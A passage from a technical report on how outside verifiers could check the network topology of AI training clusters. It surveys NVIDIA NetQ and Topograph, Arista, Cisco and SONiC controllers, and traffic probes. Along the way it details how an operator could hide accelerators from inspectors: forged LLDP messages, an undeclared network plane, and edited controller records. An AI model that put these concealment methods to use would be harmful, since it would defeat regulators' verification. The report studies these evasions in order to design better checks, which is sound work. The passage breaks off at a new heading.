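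### What would make a report usable as evidence

| Property | Score for current reports | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | None: the reports are spreadsheets and text files that anyone can edit | A signature on the report and on the data behind it |
| True links | Good against accidents, poor against deception | The evidence for each link, including any check that disagreed |
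| Completeness | Poor: a clean report can omit links that nobody checked | Every port and switch, with skipped checks and unreachable devices marked |
| Freshness | Partial: the data can be recent, but the operator chooses when to run Config Manager | Runs at times the verifier chooses, or continuous reports |
| Independence | None: the operator writes the plan, sets the exemptions and runs the tool | A plan that the verifier holds in advance, and a check by someone else |

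To commit to a plan in advance, the operator could give the verifier a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the operator later hands over the plan, the verifier can confirm that it is the same one without having kept a copy. With the Prescriptive Topology Manager, one hash would cover the whole plan, because NVIDIA recommends putting the same topology.dot file on every switch. Real plans need frequent corrections, so the operator would have to submit a new hash with each revision and explain what had changed. NVIDIA's *Config Manager Concepts* lists version history and an audit trail for configuration changes among the platform's features. Those records would help explain revisions, but the operator could rewrite them undetected unless the verifier also held their hashes.

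A fixed plan would stop an operator from quietly adding X later to clear an alert, but it would not help if the operator had left X out from the start and kept it silent. To address that case, the report has to include the ports that the plan leaves empty, with the link state, LLDP neighbour and learned hardware addresses of each. In the six-switch example with 64-port switches, this means 384 lines instead of a short list of faults. The switches already hold this information, so the main change would be to what the software reports. The report would also have to list every switch that the software dropped, as well as those it could not reach.

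A signature from the controller would not reveal changes that the operator made to the neighbour tables before the controller received them. To make those changes detectable, each switch would have to sign its own table with a key that the operator cannot use at will. Even then, the signature would confirm only what the switch recorded from the LLDP messages it received, and X can forge those messages.

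## NVIDIA Spectrum-X and NetQ: one vendor's view of a fabric in separate planes

In the six-switch example, a controller can start at any switch and reach all the others by following links. This does not work in a fabric built to NVIDIA's Spectrum-X design, because its planes meet only at the NICs, so accurate neighbour tables from every switch show several unconnected networks. NVIDIA also makes NetQ, which monitors these fabrics, and Topograph, which passes NetQ's map to other programs. A verifier who asked for the topology of a Spectrum-X cluster could well receive it from one of these two tools.

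### Planes, shuffle boxes and parallel links

In the design Khashab and colleagues describe, an 800 Gb/s ConnectX-8 NIC splits into four 200 Gb/s ports, and each port connects to a different plane. Adding a third tier of switches to the planes raises the maximum from about 128,000 endpoints to about 16 million. The NIC's hardware chooses a plane for every packet. If one plane fails, the NIC moves the traffic to the other three within 3 milliseconds. The NIC appears to software on the server as a single RoCE device, however many planes there are.

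To save cabling, NVIDIA puts passive optical shuffle boxes between the NICs and the leaf switches. According to NVIDIA's technical blog, these boxes, or trunk cables that do the same job, route fibres from each NIC to all the planes. A shuffle box never appears in LLDP data because it has no processor to create LLDP messages and no address to include in them. When a NIC port sends an LLDP message through the box, the leaf at the far end records that port as its direct neighbour.

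That record is correct, but the box makes it harder to check the map by hand. An inspector who follows a cable from a NIC reaches a box with many fibres on each side, and needs its wiring plan or an optical test to tell where each one leads. One wrongly plugged connector can also move several links at once. The switches would then report several wrong neighbours, with no entry for the box to show that the errors share a cause.

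Clusters below the maximum size often use parallel links. Khashab and colleagues give the example of 100 spines with a tenth of their ports in use, which an operator can replace with 10 full spines, each connected to every leaf by 10 parallel links instead of one. With fewer empty ports, an operator may have to unplug a declared cable to connect X. If that cable is one of ten parallel links, the leaf and the spine still have nine links between them, and a map that draws one line per pair of switches does not change, so a verifier needs the links listed port by port.

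Within a plane, the routing software uses BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), through which switches exchange information about the destinations they can reach. The software tracks topology changes, and after a permanent failure elsewhere in the plane it weights each route by its remaining capacity. BGP records are a useful second source on links. If X exchanges routes with L3, L3 lists X as a BGP neighbour even when X does not send LLDP messages. The operator can avoid this listing by giving L3 a fixed route to X, but that route would still appear in L3's routing table.

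Khashab and colleagues report that Spectrum-X runs in tens of customer clusters with more than a million GPUs in total. That total covers all Spectrum-X clusters, whether or not they have separate planes, and two of the three clusters they tested had only one plane. Separate planes are not limited to the largest clusters, since NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a two-plane design for 512 servers.

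### The six-switch example in two planes

Suppose the operator rebuilds the example with two planes and, for now, without X. The first plane keeps leaves L1 to L4 and spines S1 and S2. The second is a copy, with leaves L5 to L8 and spines S3 and S4. Each of the 16 NICs splits into two ports, which connect to the matching leaf in each plane, so a NIC on L1 is also on L5. The cluster now has 12 switches, 16 leaf–spine links and 32 NIC links.

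If all 12 switches report their switch neighbours correctly, the result is two networks of six switches and eight links each. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* calls each plane a separate fabric, which is a fair description of the switches but would mislead someone counting accelerators. With one accelerator behind each NIC, the count depends on what the verifier knows about the NIC ports:

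| What the verifier has | What the map shows |
|---|---|
| Links between switches only | Two networks of 6 switches, with no accelerators |
| The same, plus the 32 NIC ports as separate devices | Two clusters of 16 accelerators |
| The same, plus which two ports belong to each NIC | One cluster of 16 accelerators |

An operator could also use planes to make a cluster look smaller than it is. Suppose the operator declares two unconnected clusters of 16 accelerators, each with one plane, and says the second port of every NIC is unused, when those 32 ports actually lead to undeclared switches that join the clusters. An inspector who examined every port on the declared switches would find nothing wrong, because no hidden cables connect to them. The 32 accelerators could train together over the hidden plane with half of each NIC's bandwidth, which is far more useful than a single cable to X. With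 four-port NICs, the operator could declare three planes and hide the fourth, which would look less odd than leaving half the bandwidth unused.

To find the hidden plane, the verifier has to examine the NICs, using information held on the servers. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* describes setting the number of planes in the NIC's firmware. An NVIDIA preview feature for Kubernetes clusters lets the operator name each network interface after its NIC, plane and rail (the group of NICs in the same position in every server). The verifier could use these names to see which ports belong together, but the operator writes the naming template.

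LLDP could also join the planes if both ports of a NIC announced the same chassis ID. But if the operator gives the ports different IDs, one NIC looks like two. Separate NICs could also be mistaken for one if they share an ID. Matching ports by server name is too coarse, because a server's management port has the same server name and would add the front-end network to the map.

### What NetQ collects

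NetQ gathers data from both switches and servers, so it can hold the information needed to join the planes. NVIDIA's *NetQ Components* lists NetQ's sources as Ethernet switches, DPUs (data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors), hosts and NVLink fabrics. Agents on Cumulus Linux switches send LLDP and BGP data, routes, hardware address tables and the state of each interface. Agents on servers send the same kinds of data, plus the addresses of the server and its containers. If the operator installs agents only on the switches, NetQ has the same difficulty joining the planes as any other system that collects data only from switches.

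The agents send their data to a central server, and NetQ answers queries from there without contacting the devices again. According to NVIDIA's user guide, each record has a timestamp from the clock of the switch or server where the agent runs. NetQ also keeps a history, and NVIDIA advertises that it can replay the network's state at any time in the past. If the operator unplugged a cable on the morning of an inspection, the verifier could ask for the network's state from the previous night. But the operator sets the clocks and owns the server that stores the history.

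NetQ's server checks for agents that stop sending data, and the topology view marks each agent "fresh" or "rotten". A switch that never had an agent does not trigger this warning. NVIDIA's *Network Topology* describes the view as showing monitored devices, in tiers that the operator assigns. X might therefore be missing from the diagram even if L3's agent had reported an LLDP entry for it, so a verifier should ask for the LLDP entries as well as the diagram.

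NVIDIA will end service for NetQ on 21 November 2029 and offers no direct migration to its successor, Minerva, so any inspection procedure built on NetQ would need replacing within a few years. Minerva builds a graph of GPUs, SuperNICs (NVIDIA's name for its AI network cards), switches, cables and the jobs running on them, according to *NVIDIA launches Minerva to monitor sprawling AI factory GPU fleets* (Rojas, 2026). A graph that includes the NICs could join the planes directly, and the job data could show which accelerators were training together, which cabling alone cannot show. *NVIDIA Adds Workload Monitoring to Its Minerva AI Factory Platform* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Minerva was still in beta with limited availability in October 2026.

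### From NetQ's graph to a scheduler's tree

Topograph supplies topology to job schedulers, the programs that decide which servers run which job. A scheduler tries to place a job on servers that are close together in the network. NVIDIA's *NetQ Topology Provider* describes how Topograph gets the data from NetQ:

1. It logs in with a username and password, and receives an access token and a list of "premises", the parts of the deployment that the account can see.
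2. It selects each premises that has topology data.
3. It fetches the topology graph for that premises.
4. It reduces the graph to a tree of switches.
5. In a separate call, it fetches records of the servers and groups those that share an NVLink domain. If this call fails, Topograph logs a warning and returns only the switch tree.

Topograph then merges the results from all the premises. The login lets NetQ authenticate the requester, but it gives a verifier no lasting proof of where the answer came from. The login also limits what the answer covers. If the operator registered the two planes as separate premises and gave an inspector access to only one, the inspector would receive a map of that plane with no sign of the other.

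The fourth step discards most of the links, because a tree with n vertices has only n − 1 edges. One plane of the example has 6 switches and 8 links between them, so a tree that keeps all the switches can keep at most 5 of the links. The 131,072-GPU design of Araujo and colleagues has 6,144 switches and about a million leaf–spine links, of which a tree could keep at most 6,143.

In the format of Slurm, a widely used scheduler, the entry for L1 and the top of the tree could look like this, with one NIC per server:

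`SwitchName=L1 Nodes=server[1-4]`

`SwitchName=core Switches=L[1-4]`

These lines omit port numbers and parallel links, and "core" stands for both spines. A tree also gives each server only one parent, so it can't show that a server connects to L1 in one plane and L5 in the other. A scheduler can do without these details because it only needs to know which servers are near each other. It doesn't need X either, unless X leads to servers where it can run jobs.

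Topograph can also return its results as JSON, with a record for each server. But NVIDIA's *Topograph Graph Engine* explains that this option only formats the graph Topograph already has, so it cannot restore links that the reduction removed. A verifier should ask for NetQ's own graph, as it stands after the third step.

The tree can also be older than NetQ's data. On Kubernetes, Topograph builds a new topology when a server goes down or comes online, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*. Moving a cable from one spine to another doesn't necessarily cause either event, so the scheduler may keep using the old tree.

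### NET01 and logical switches

NVIDIA is itself an outsider when it rents GPU capacity from cloud companies, and the requirements that NVIDIA (2026) sets for them include access to topology data. Under requirement NET01, the cloud company must provide an interface that lists the switches between each server and the core of the network. Every switch needs a unique and stable identifier, but a "switch" may be "a physical switch or a logical connectivity domain".

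In the two-plane example, the cloud company could treat L1 and L5 as one logical leaf and all four spines as one logical core. Every server would then have a two-item list, such as "leaf group 1, core". That answer would meet the requirement without revealing how many switches the cluster has, which ports they use or whether L3 has a cable to X.

Logical domains make accelerators easier to count, because two servers that correctly list the same core can reach each other, and the verifier doesn't need to work out how the planes join. Another of NVIDIA's requirements covers the number of GPUs in each server, so the verifier could add them up. But the verifier would have to take the grouping on trust, because the answer doesn't include the links needed to check it.

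This matters less to NVIDIA, which wants the data for placing jobs. A tenant given the wrong groups may notice that its jobs run slowly, but a regulator runs no jobs on the cluster and so can't notice the error this way. NVIDIA tests compliance with its requirements where it can, and otherwise relies on self-grading and a review.

### How authoritative is NetQ's map?

The *NetQ Topology Provider* page recommends NetQ for Spectrum-X because it has "authoritative, real-time visibility into the fabric". The page compares NetQ with tools that discover InfiniBand networks and with labels that people maintain by hand. The description is reasonable for a scheduler, since NetQ uses current data and can detect links that are still up but performing badly. A verifier needs more from the word:

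| Property | NetQ's graph | Topograph's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | None: NVIDIA describes a login for the reader, but no signature on the data | None, for the same reason |
| True links | Good against accidents, poor against deception | Fair for which servers are close together, but a line in the tree may not match any one cable |
| Completeness | Partial: depends on which devices have agents and what the account can see | Poor: the tree leaves out links by design |
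| Freshness | Good if the operator is honest: near real-time data and a history | Partial: a cable can move without causing an update |
| Independence | None: the operator runs the agents, the server and the accounts | None |

Deception takes more work with NetQ than with plain LLDP. To keep an active link to X out of NetQ's data, an operator may have to hide or falsify BGP sessions, routes and hardware addresses as well as the LLDP entry, and keep them consistent over time. But altering the data on NetQ's central server could be simpler than altering it on each switch.

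### Symmetry groups as a check on the map

Engineers can also use traffic to test the map. Spectrum-X switches send each packet through one of the least busy suitable ports, so ports that do the same job should carry nearly equal traffic. Khashab and colleagues call sets of such ports symmetry groups, such as the uplinks of a leaf, the rails and the planes. Engineers look for a port that differs from the rest of its group, because a difference often indicates faulty hardware or a software bug.

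In the two-plane example, L3 and L7 serve the same four NICs. Suppose these NICs together send 400 Gb/s to servers on other leaves. They put about 200 Gb/s on each plane, and each leaf divides its share between two uplinks, so each of the four uplinks carries about 100 Gb/s. Now suppose the operator reconnects L3's second uplink port from S2 to X and forges the LLDP messages so that the neighbour tables still show a link to S2. L3 then has to send its whole 200 Gb/s through its first uplink, while L7's uplinks still carry 100 Gb/s each. The operator could exchange enough traffic with X to hide the difference in long averages, but Spectrum-X can take measurements at intervals of 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds, and matching the traffic that closely would be much harder.

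The same idea might help a verifier join the planes without relying on names, because two ports on one NIC should be busy and idle at the same times. But during training, thousands of NICs send data in synchronised bursts, so many unrelated ports would also match. The result would be clearer if one NIC sent test traffic while the others were idle.

Uneven traffic does not prove that there is a hidden cable, because a misconfigured NIC or communication library can also cause it, as can the failure of a distant link, after which the switches favour some routes by design. The operator also administers the switches and NICs that supply the measurements. Some hidden connections would not disturb the pattern at all, such as the original cable to X on port 7 of L3, which belongs to no symmetry group. If the operator hides a whole plane, traffic on the declared switches can stay even, because none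 of them connects to the NIC ports that lead to the hidden plane.

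## Arista, Cisco and SONiC fabrics: how far controllers see across vendors

NetQ mostly covers NVIDIA equipment, but many clusters use switches from Arista, Cisco or smaller makers whose hardware runs SONiC. Arista, Cisco and Juniper each sell a controller, and how much of a mixed fabric each one maps depends on what the operator connects to it.

A controller manages a switch if it can change the switch's configuration, and only monitors it if it can read data but change nothing. Monitoring is enough to map the topology. A controller may also list a switch that it neither manages nor monitors if a neighbouring switch has reported it through LLDP. The controller then has no data from the switch itself, such as what its other ports connect to.

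### Arista CloudVision

CloudVision manages switches that run Arista's operating system, EOS. According to Arista Federal, the switches stream their state into a data store called NetDL, which keeps a history and can take in third-party data. Futuriom's *Arista Load Balances AI, Gets Oracle Onboard* (2025) reported that an extension called CV UNO can view other vendors' networks but can't change their devices.

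Arista's *CloudVision Sensor Deployment Guide* (2024) explains how CV UNO gets this data. The operator installs a sensor (an on-site virtual machine) and registers outside devices as data sources. The sensor then queries other makers' switches over SNMP for their system details, interfaces and LLDP neighbours. It can also read a list of servers from VMware's management software.

Polled data can lag behind streamed data. Arista (2025), announcing new features for AI clusters, warned that SNMP polling "can miss critical updates" because it relies on periodic queries. If someone connects a cable to a polled switch and removes it before the next query, the controller's map may never show that link.

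Suppose vendor A in the six-switch example is Arista and CloudVision polls vendor B's switches. If the operator registers L3, L4 and S2, CloudVision can collect both ends of all 8 leaf–spine links. It will also collect L3's link to X if X sends LLDP messages.

Now suppose the operator leaves L3 unregistered. S1 and S2 still report it as a neighbour, and CloudVision's diagram includes connected neighbours, according to Arista's *Topology View*. L3 appears with both its uplinks, like any other leaf, and the map lacks only its four NIC links and the cable to X. Arista offers an agent that streams data from NICs or servers. If the servers on L3 ran it, and the data included their LLDP neighbours, the map would show the four NIC links and match the 24 declared links exactly, still without the cable to X. A verifier should check which switches supplied data, not just which ones appear in the diagram.

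The diagram can also differ from the data behind it. Users can change a device's type, so an operator could relabel X from a switch to an "Endpoint Device". According to Arista's *CloudVision Topology*, the diagram includes several kinds of tunnel, which connect devices in software and may cross many cables or none of the declared ones. The diagram connects two devices if they share at least one link, and shows each link's details only in a side panel. As with NetQ's diagram, a verifier also needs the LLDP records.

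CloudVision can authenticate the switches that send it data. Arista's *CloudVision CVP Configuration Guide* (2024) explains how to use certificates with TerminAttr, the program that streams data from EOS, and how to switch back to shared keys. Like SNMPv3, the certificates protect the connection but leave no signature on the stored records. The sensor guide also describes an option to skip certificate verification for VMware servers, but the sensor then can't tell the real management server from an impostor.

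One advantage of CV UNO for a verifier is that Arista runs the cloud service that stores the data. A verifier could ask Arista for the records, and an operator might find it hard to alter those already stored there. But the operator has the sensor's root password and could falsify the data from polled switches before it leaves the site.

### Cisco Nexus Dashboard and Hyperfabric

Cisco's data sheet for Nexus Dashboard (2026) lists support for NX-OS switches, Cisco's ACI fabrics and SONiC on Cisco's N9100 switches. It also lists support for two other Cisco operating systems, IOS-XE and IOS-XR, in what Cisco calls external fabrics. Phillips (2025), in *The New Nexus Dashboard*, also puts third-party networks in this category and says it is mainly used to connect other fabrics.

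This category is a poor fit for a fabric that mixes leaves and spines from different vendors. If vendor B in the example were Cisco, Nexus Dashboard could manage L3, L4 and S2 as an AI fabric. The operator would have to add vendor A's switches as an external network, and the software might not accept those models. Techstrong TV's *Unified Data Center Network Operations with Cisco Nexus Dashboard* describes support for third-party fabrics that use VXLAN, a common tunnelling method, as promised for the future.

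Nexus Dashboard collects more data from the server end. Its data sheet lists telemetry from server NICs and a history of where servers have been connected. In version 4.2, Cisco added an LLDP-based integration with NVIDIA's NICs to route traffic around congestion. The inventory also covers connected GPUs, according to Techstrong TV's *Cisco Reference Architectures for AI Networking with the Nexus Dashboard*.

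Its size limits matter for the largest clusters. Phillips gives a maximum of 500 switches for one installation of version 4.1, and a planned maximum of 4,000 across 12 linked installations for version 4.2. The 131,072-GPU design of Araujo and colleagues has 6,144 switches, so a verifier would have to join at least two maps even under the higher limit.

In Cisco's own AI clusters, one program comes close to mapping everything. In 2025 Cisco described a 256-GPU and a 512-GPU cluster in which one Nexus Dashboard runs the GPU fabric, the combined front-end and storage network, and the management network. This was possible because all three networks used only Cisco switches. Cisco also supplied the optics and the controller and operated the clusters, so a verifier would have had to rely on Cisco for all its information.

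The parts list for the smaller cluster offers a check that does not rely on the controller. Its GPU fabric used 512 cables and 768 optical transceivers (the plug-in modules that convert signals to light) for its switches. The design needs 256 links to NICs and 256 between leaves and spines. A NIC link takes one switch transceiver and a leaf–spine link takes two:

256 + (2 × 256) = 768

Both totals match exactly. A verifier could get similar figures from a supplier's delivery records, but those records wouldn't show where the operator installed the parts, and a cable to X could come from the spares.

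Cisco planned to expand its clusters with Nexus Hyperfabric AI, a package of servers, storage and a cloud-based network controller. If Cisco stores the map in the cloud, a verifier could ask Cisco for it, as with Arista's service. But Nexus Dashboard can run fully offline, and then the operator may hold the only copy.

### SONiC, Apstra and controllers that operators write

SONiC runs on switches from many makers, but a controller that supports SONiC may not support all of those switches. Cisco's data sheet lists only the N9100, and Cisco's *From purchase to production* describes the company's own validated version of SONiC for its N9000 family. NVIDIA's Cable Validation Tool likewise lists SONiC only on NVIDIA's switches. An operator running SONiC on another maker's hardware could probably use Arista's sensor, because SONiC can answer SNMP queries.

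Juniper has long sold Apstra as a controller for several vendors' switches. Past releases managed Arista EOS, Cisco NX-OS and some SONiC switches as well as Juniper's own, which made Apstra the best fit here for a mixed fabric. The list of supported switches changes between releases, so a verifier would have to check it for the version in use. Juniper's *Neighbors View (Staged)*, from an older release, describes an option to show unused ports. This view shows the planned network, so it can't confirm that those ports are empty.

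| Controller | Manages | Only monitors | NICs and servers | Source of links | Signature on exported map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudVision | Arista EOS | Other makers' switches, over SNMP | Through an agent or VMware | LLDP, plus tunnels | None described |
| Nexus Dashboard | NX-OS, ACI, IOS-XE, IOS-XR | Third-party networks, as external fabrics | NIC telemetry and server locations | Discovery, including LLDP | None described |
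| Nexus Dashboard for SONiC | SONiC on Cisco's N9100 | No other maker's SONiC switches listed | As above, where supported | As above | None described |
| Apstra | Junos; in past releases also EOS, NX-OS and some SONiC | Servers that run its agent | Through the agent | A plan, compared with LLDP | None described |

As an example for the last column, Cisco's data sheet lists Nexus Dashboard exports through Kafka (a system for streaming data between programs), syslog, SNMP and email, as well as CSV and PDF reports, but its description of these features doesn't mention a signature.

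The largest operators often write their own controllers. Google built one called Orion, and Meta runs its own switch software, FBOSS. Microsoft runs SONiC in its Azure cloud, according to *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026). Such an operator can cover every make of switch it buys, so its controller may hold the most complete map. But a verifier can't compare a private controller with a version sold to other customers, and no vendor stores a second copy of the map.

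### SAKURAONE: an open system with one kind of switch

SAKURAONE is an 800-GPU cluster that the Japanese cloud company SAKURA internet built for training language models and similar work. Its 100 servers form two pods of 50. Each server has eight NICs for the GPU fabric, and each NIC connects to a different one of the pod's eight leaf switches. All 16 leaf switches connect to the same eight spine switches.

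Every switch in the fabric is an Edgecore model that uses Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip and runs SONiC. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, 2025), an earlier paper on the cluster, explains that SAKURA chose this "white-box" design, in which the hardware and the operating system come from different suppliers, to reduce costs. The cluster was the only system among the world's 100 fastest supercomputers with a fully open networking stack.

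The published design gives enough detail to estimate the number of links roughly. Fifty NICs at 400 Gb/s can send 20,000 Gb/s into each leaf. The design's "full-bisection bandwidth" implies that the leaf can carry all of that to the spines, which takes at least 25 uplinks at 800 Gb/s. Spreading the uplinks evenly over 8 spines raises the number to 32 per leaf, or 4 to each spine. The fabric would then have 512 leaf–spine links and 800 NIC links. The leaf–spine links would fill all 64 ports on every spine, but each leaf would have about 7 ports left over, so an inspector looking for hidden cables should start with the leaves.

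Because the 24 switches are identical, one program that read SONiC's neighbour tables could have mapped the whole GPU fabric. It would have had data from both ends of each leaf–spine link, but only from the switch end of each NIC link unless it also collected data from the servers. The storage network uses its own switches and two more NICs in each server, so the program would have needed access to those switches to map that network too.

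SAKURAONE's monitoring runs over a separate management network in read-only mode, which would also suit an inspector's account. But when Konishi and colleagues measured the traffic of a 64-server job that used both pods, they had switch counters only for the first pod. A map drawn from that pod's leaves alone would have included 400 of the 800 NIC links and half of the leaf–spine links.

Switch faults could also disrupt mapping. Konishi and colleagues recorded 21 faults in the cluster during three months of operation, 5 of them in leaf or spine switches. The switch faults included reboots and errors in learning hardware addresses, which some cable-checking tools use to identify a neighbour. Thirteen of the 21 faults occurred in the first month, so a map made in a cluster's first weeks is likely to have more gaps than a later one.

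### The AMD cluster: two networks and separate rails

*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov et al., 2025) describes a cluster that the AI company Zyphra used to train a language model. Each server has eight AMD GPUs, each with its own AMD Pollara NIC, and the NICs connect to Arista switches. A group of 30 servers, or 240 GPUs, shares four leaf switches, and each leaf connects to four spines.

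The fabric uses a "rails-only" design, which saves switches by not connecting NICs in different positions in the servers. If each of the four leaves has its own set of spines, as the description suggests, the switches form four separate networks. Spectrum-X planes meet at the NIC, but here each NIC belongs to one GPU and one network, so the networks meet only inside the servers, where AMD's Infinity Fabric links the eight GPUs.

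For one group of 30 servers, perfect data from every switch and NIC would therefore show four clusters of 60 GPUs instead of one cluster of 240. A verifier would also need to know which NICs share a server, and could check this by opening a few servers, since their internal layout is standard.

CloudVision was best placed to map this fabric because Arista made all the switches in it. It could have read both ends of every leaf–spine link, and an agent on the servers might have supplied the NIC ends and the server names needed to join the four networks.

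That map would still have omitted a second, physically separate network that connects the same servers. It carries datasets, saved copies of the model and management traffic through another network card in each server. CloudVision could have mapped this network only if the operator had added its switches to CloudVision. The second network gives each server about 200 Gb/s, a sixteenth of the 3,200 Gb/s on the training fabric. This is slow for training across sites, but more than enough to copy a model to undeclared accelerators.

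For a verifier who receives any of these controllers' maps, the five properties look like this:

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic origin | None | Certificates can protect the switch's connection to the controller, but no documentation describes a signed map |
| True links | Good against accidents, poor against deception | The controller can compare both ends, but the operator can change both |
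| Completeness | Partial | The operator chooses which switches and networks to add |
| Freshness | Good for streamed data, partial for polled data | A cable can come and go between two queries |
| Independence | None on the operator's site, slight in a vendor's cloud | A vendor can keep a copy, but the operator administers the devices that supply it |

### Do several vendors make several witnesses?

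If an Arista switch and a Cisco switch in a mixed fabric give matching reports about a cable, a verifier has evidence from two rival companies' products. How much this makes up for the lack of independence depends on what the two switches have in common.

Suppose the software on each switch misreports a given link with probability p, and the errors are unrelated. The chance that both ends are wrong is p², and the chance that they agree on the same wrong answer is at most that. If a shared component makes both ends give the same wrong answer with probability q, the upper limit rises to

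q + (1 − q)p²

For illustration, suppose p is one in a thousand and q is one in ten thousand. Without the shared component, at most about 2 of the 2.1 million links in the 131,072-GPU design would have matching errors. With it, the limit is about 210, so even a rare common fault matters more than the ordinary errors of each switch.

Switches from different brands can share chips and networking technology. Cisco's N9100 contains an NVIDIA chip, according to IT News Africa's *Cisco Introduces Major Advancements* (2025), and APMdigest reports that Cisco and NVIDIA have also demonstrated Spectrum-X networking on Cisco's own chip. Broadcom supplies several rival switch makers. Its Tomahawk 5 is in SAKURAONE's Edgecore switches and in Arista's 7060X6 series, which the AMD cluster uses, so the two clusters have the same switch chip despite their different switch brands and operating systems. Broadcom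 also sells NICs (Vaidya, 2026, *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*), so its chips can be at both ends of the link between a NIC and a switch.

Suppose that in the six-switch example, vendor A is Arista, with EOS on Tomahawk 5, and vendor B is Edgecore, with SONiC on the same chip. The link from L3 to S1 then has these layers in common:

| Layer | What it does for the map | Shared by L3 and S1? |
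|---|---|---|
| Switch chip | Detects the link and passes LLDP messages to the switch's processor | Yes |
| Chip interface library | Lets the operating system control the chip | Probably in part, since Broadcom supplies low-level software for its chips |
| Switch operating system | Sends LLDP messages and stores the neighbour table | No |
| Optics | Carry the signal between the switches | Often, if the operator buys them from one supplier |
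| Controller | Collects and compares the tables | Yes, if one controller reads both |
| Administrator's credentials | Give access to both switches | Yes, in an ordinary cluster |

SONiC's Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI) complicates the library row. SAI is a standard set of commands that SONiC uses to control chips from different makers, but each maker writes the code that carries them out. In the production cluster that mixes NVIDIA and Broadcom chips, the two kinds of switch therefore share the commands but run different chip makers' code.

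SONiC and Cumulus Linux are different operating systems, but both use the open-source program lldpd for LLDP, so a bug in it could affect both ends of a link between them. Optics matter less for false entries, because an ordinary transceiver that fails can break a link but can't add a nonexistent neighbour.

### The four cross-vendor links

The example's cross-vendor links are L1–S2, L2–S2, L3–S1 and L4–S1. Suppose a bug stops SONiC from deleting expired neighbour entries, and a technician removes the cable between L1 and S2. S2 runs SONiC and keeps its entry for L1. L1 runs EOS and deletes its entry for S2 within two minutes, so the controller finds a mismatch. If the technician instead removes the cable between L3 and S2, both SONiC switches keep their old entries and the controller continues to confirm a link that no longer exists. For this kind of error, the reports from the two ends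 of each cross-vendor link are independent, so comparing them is useful.

An operator who wants to deceive a verifier removes that independence, because they can log in to both ends of all four links. Falsifying an entry takes different methods on EOS and SONiC, so having two vendors adds some work, unless the operator edits the controller's records instead.

A single account may be enough to reach switches of every brand, because operators commonly manage their logins through one central system. Whoever controls that system can log in to all the switches it covers. Cisco's data sheet lists several such systems for access to Nexus Dashboard, as well as single sign-on across linked installations.

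Vendor diversity doesn't help with the cable from L3 to X either, because only one end of it is on a declared switch.

In the two documented clusters, only the links between NICs and switches connect different vendors' equipment. SAKURAONE has NVIDIA NICs and Edgecore leaves, and the AMD cluster has AMD NICs and Arista leaves, while each cluster's leaf–spine links connect switches of one make. The vendor difference helps with counting accelerators, since a software error at one end of a NIC link is unlikely to recur at the other. But the controller has to collect data from the servers to compare the two ends, and many controllers don't do this by default.

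Separate administrators would improve the evidence more than separate vendors would. When a customer rents whole servers from a cloud company, the customer may control the NICs while the cloud company controls the switches. If each gave the verifier its own LLDP records, neither could falsify both ends of a NIC link without the other's help. However, the customer could confirm only the links to its own servers, not those to the spines or to other ports on the leaves. A customer that wanted to hide the size of its training runs might also help the cloud company falsify the records.

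## Testing the map with traffic: OpenAI's probes and Google's counters

Matching LLDP entries at the two ends of a cable show that both switches have received announcements, but not that the link carries data. OpenAI tests this by sending small packets, called probes, across every link in its training clusters. Google has tested a different method on the network between its data centers, comparing the bytes entering each link with those leaving it. Both methods work with switches from several makers.

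### Fixed routes in the MRC clusters

Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) is an extension of RoCE that OpenAI developed with Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Intel. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), it runs on all the company's largest clusters of NVIDIA GB200 chips, including a site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. Ordinary RoCE sends each transfer along one path, whereas MRC spreads a transfer's packets over a hundred or more paths across all the planes. If a packet goes missing, the NIC stops using the path it took within tens of microseconds.

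At full size, the eight-plane design that Araujo and colleagues describe has 512 leaves and 256 spines in each plane. Every leaf has 256 ports for NICs and one link to each spine in its plane. The design needs three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical parts as a three-tier network of the same bandwidth.

The switches in these clusters don't run a dynamic routing protocol such as BGP. Instead, each switch has a fixed forwarding table, which almost never changes after installation. Araujo and colleagues turned dynamic routing off because they found that it interfered with MRC after a failure. The NICs avoided the broken path first, and then the switches changed their routes and unbalanced the traffic.

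A switch without BGP has no list of BGP neighbours in which X could appear, so a verifier loses one source of evidence. But fixed tables are easier to audit, because the operator could give the verifier a hash of each table at installation, and adding a route to an undeclared switch later would change that hash.

### How a packet names the switches on its path

The sending NIC chooses the whole path and writes it into the packet's destination address, using SRv6 (segment routing over IPv6). The first 32 of the address's 128 bits are the same throughout the fabric, and the rest hold up to six 16-bit identifiers, one for each switch on the path.

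Filsfils, Camarillo and colleagues (2026), in *SRv6 for Deterministic Path Placement in AI Backends*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, give addresses for a fabric that also has four leaves and two spines. With their numbering, L1 to L4 have the identifiers 0100 to 0400, S1 has 0500 and S2 has 0600. A server on L3 can test its leaf's link to S1 like this:

1. The server's NIC creates a probe addressed to itself and wraps it in an outer packet with the destination 5f00:0:0300:0500:0300::, which means "L3, then S1, then L3".
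2. L3 finds its own identifier, 0300, at the front of the list. It shifts the list 16 bits to the left, which erases that identifier and leaves 5f00:0:0500:0300::. Its table gives port 1 for 0500, so it sends the packet to S1.
3. S1 erases 0500 in the same way and sends the packet out of port 3, back to L3.
4. L3 finds that 0300 is now the last identifier. It removes the outer packet and delivers the probe to the server that sent it.

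In OpenAI's clusters, the address also includes an identifier for the NIC, which unwraps the probe. Switches handle the probe in their forwarding hardware, like any other data, so a server can send probes far more often than ordinary pings, which a switch's processor has to answer.

The identifiers in this example specify only switches, so if L3 and S1 had ten parallel links, the address would not determine which one the probe took. SRv6 also has identifiers for individual ports, which a verifier would need to test every parallel link.

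*The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) lists source routing as optional. An MRC cluster can instead let switches choose paths by hashing the packet's header. Probes in such a cluster would be harder to interpret, since nobody could be sure which links they had crossed.

### Clustermapper

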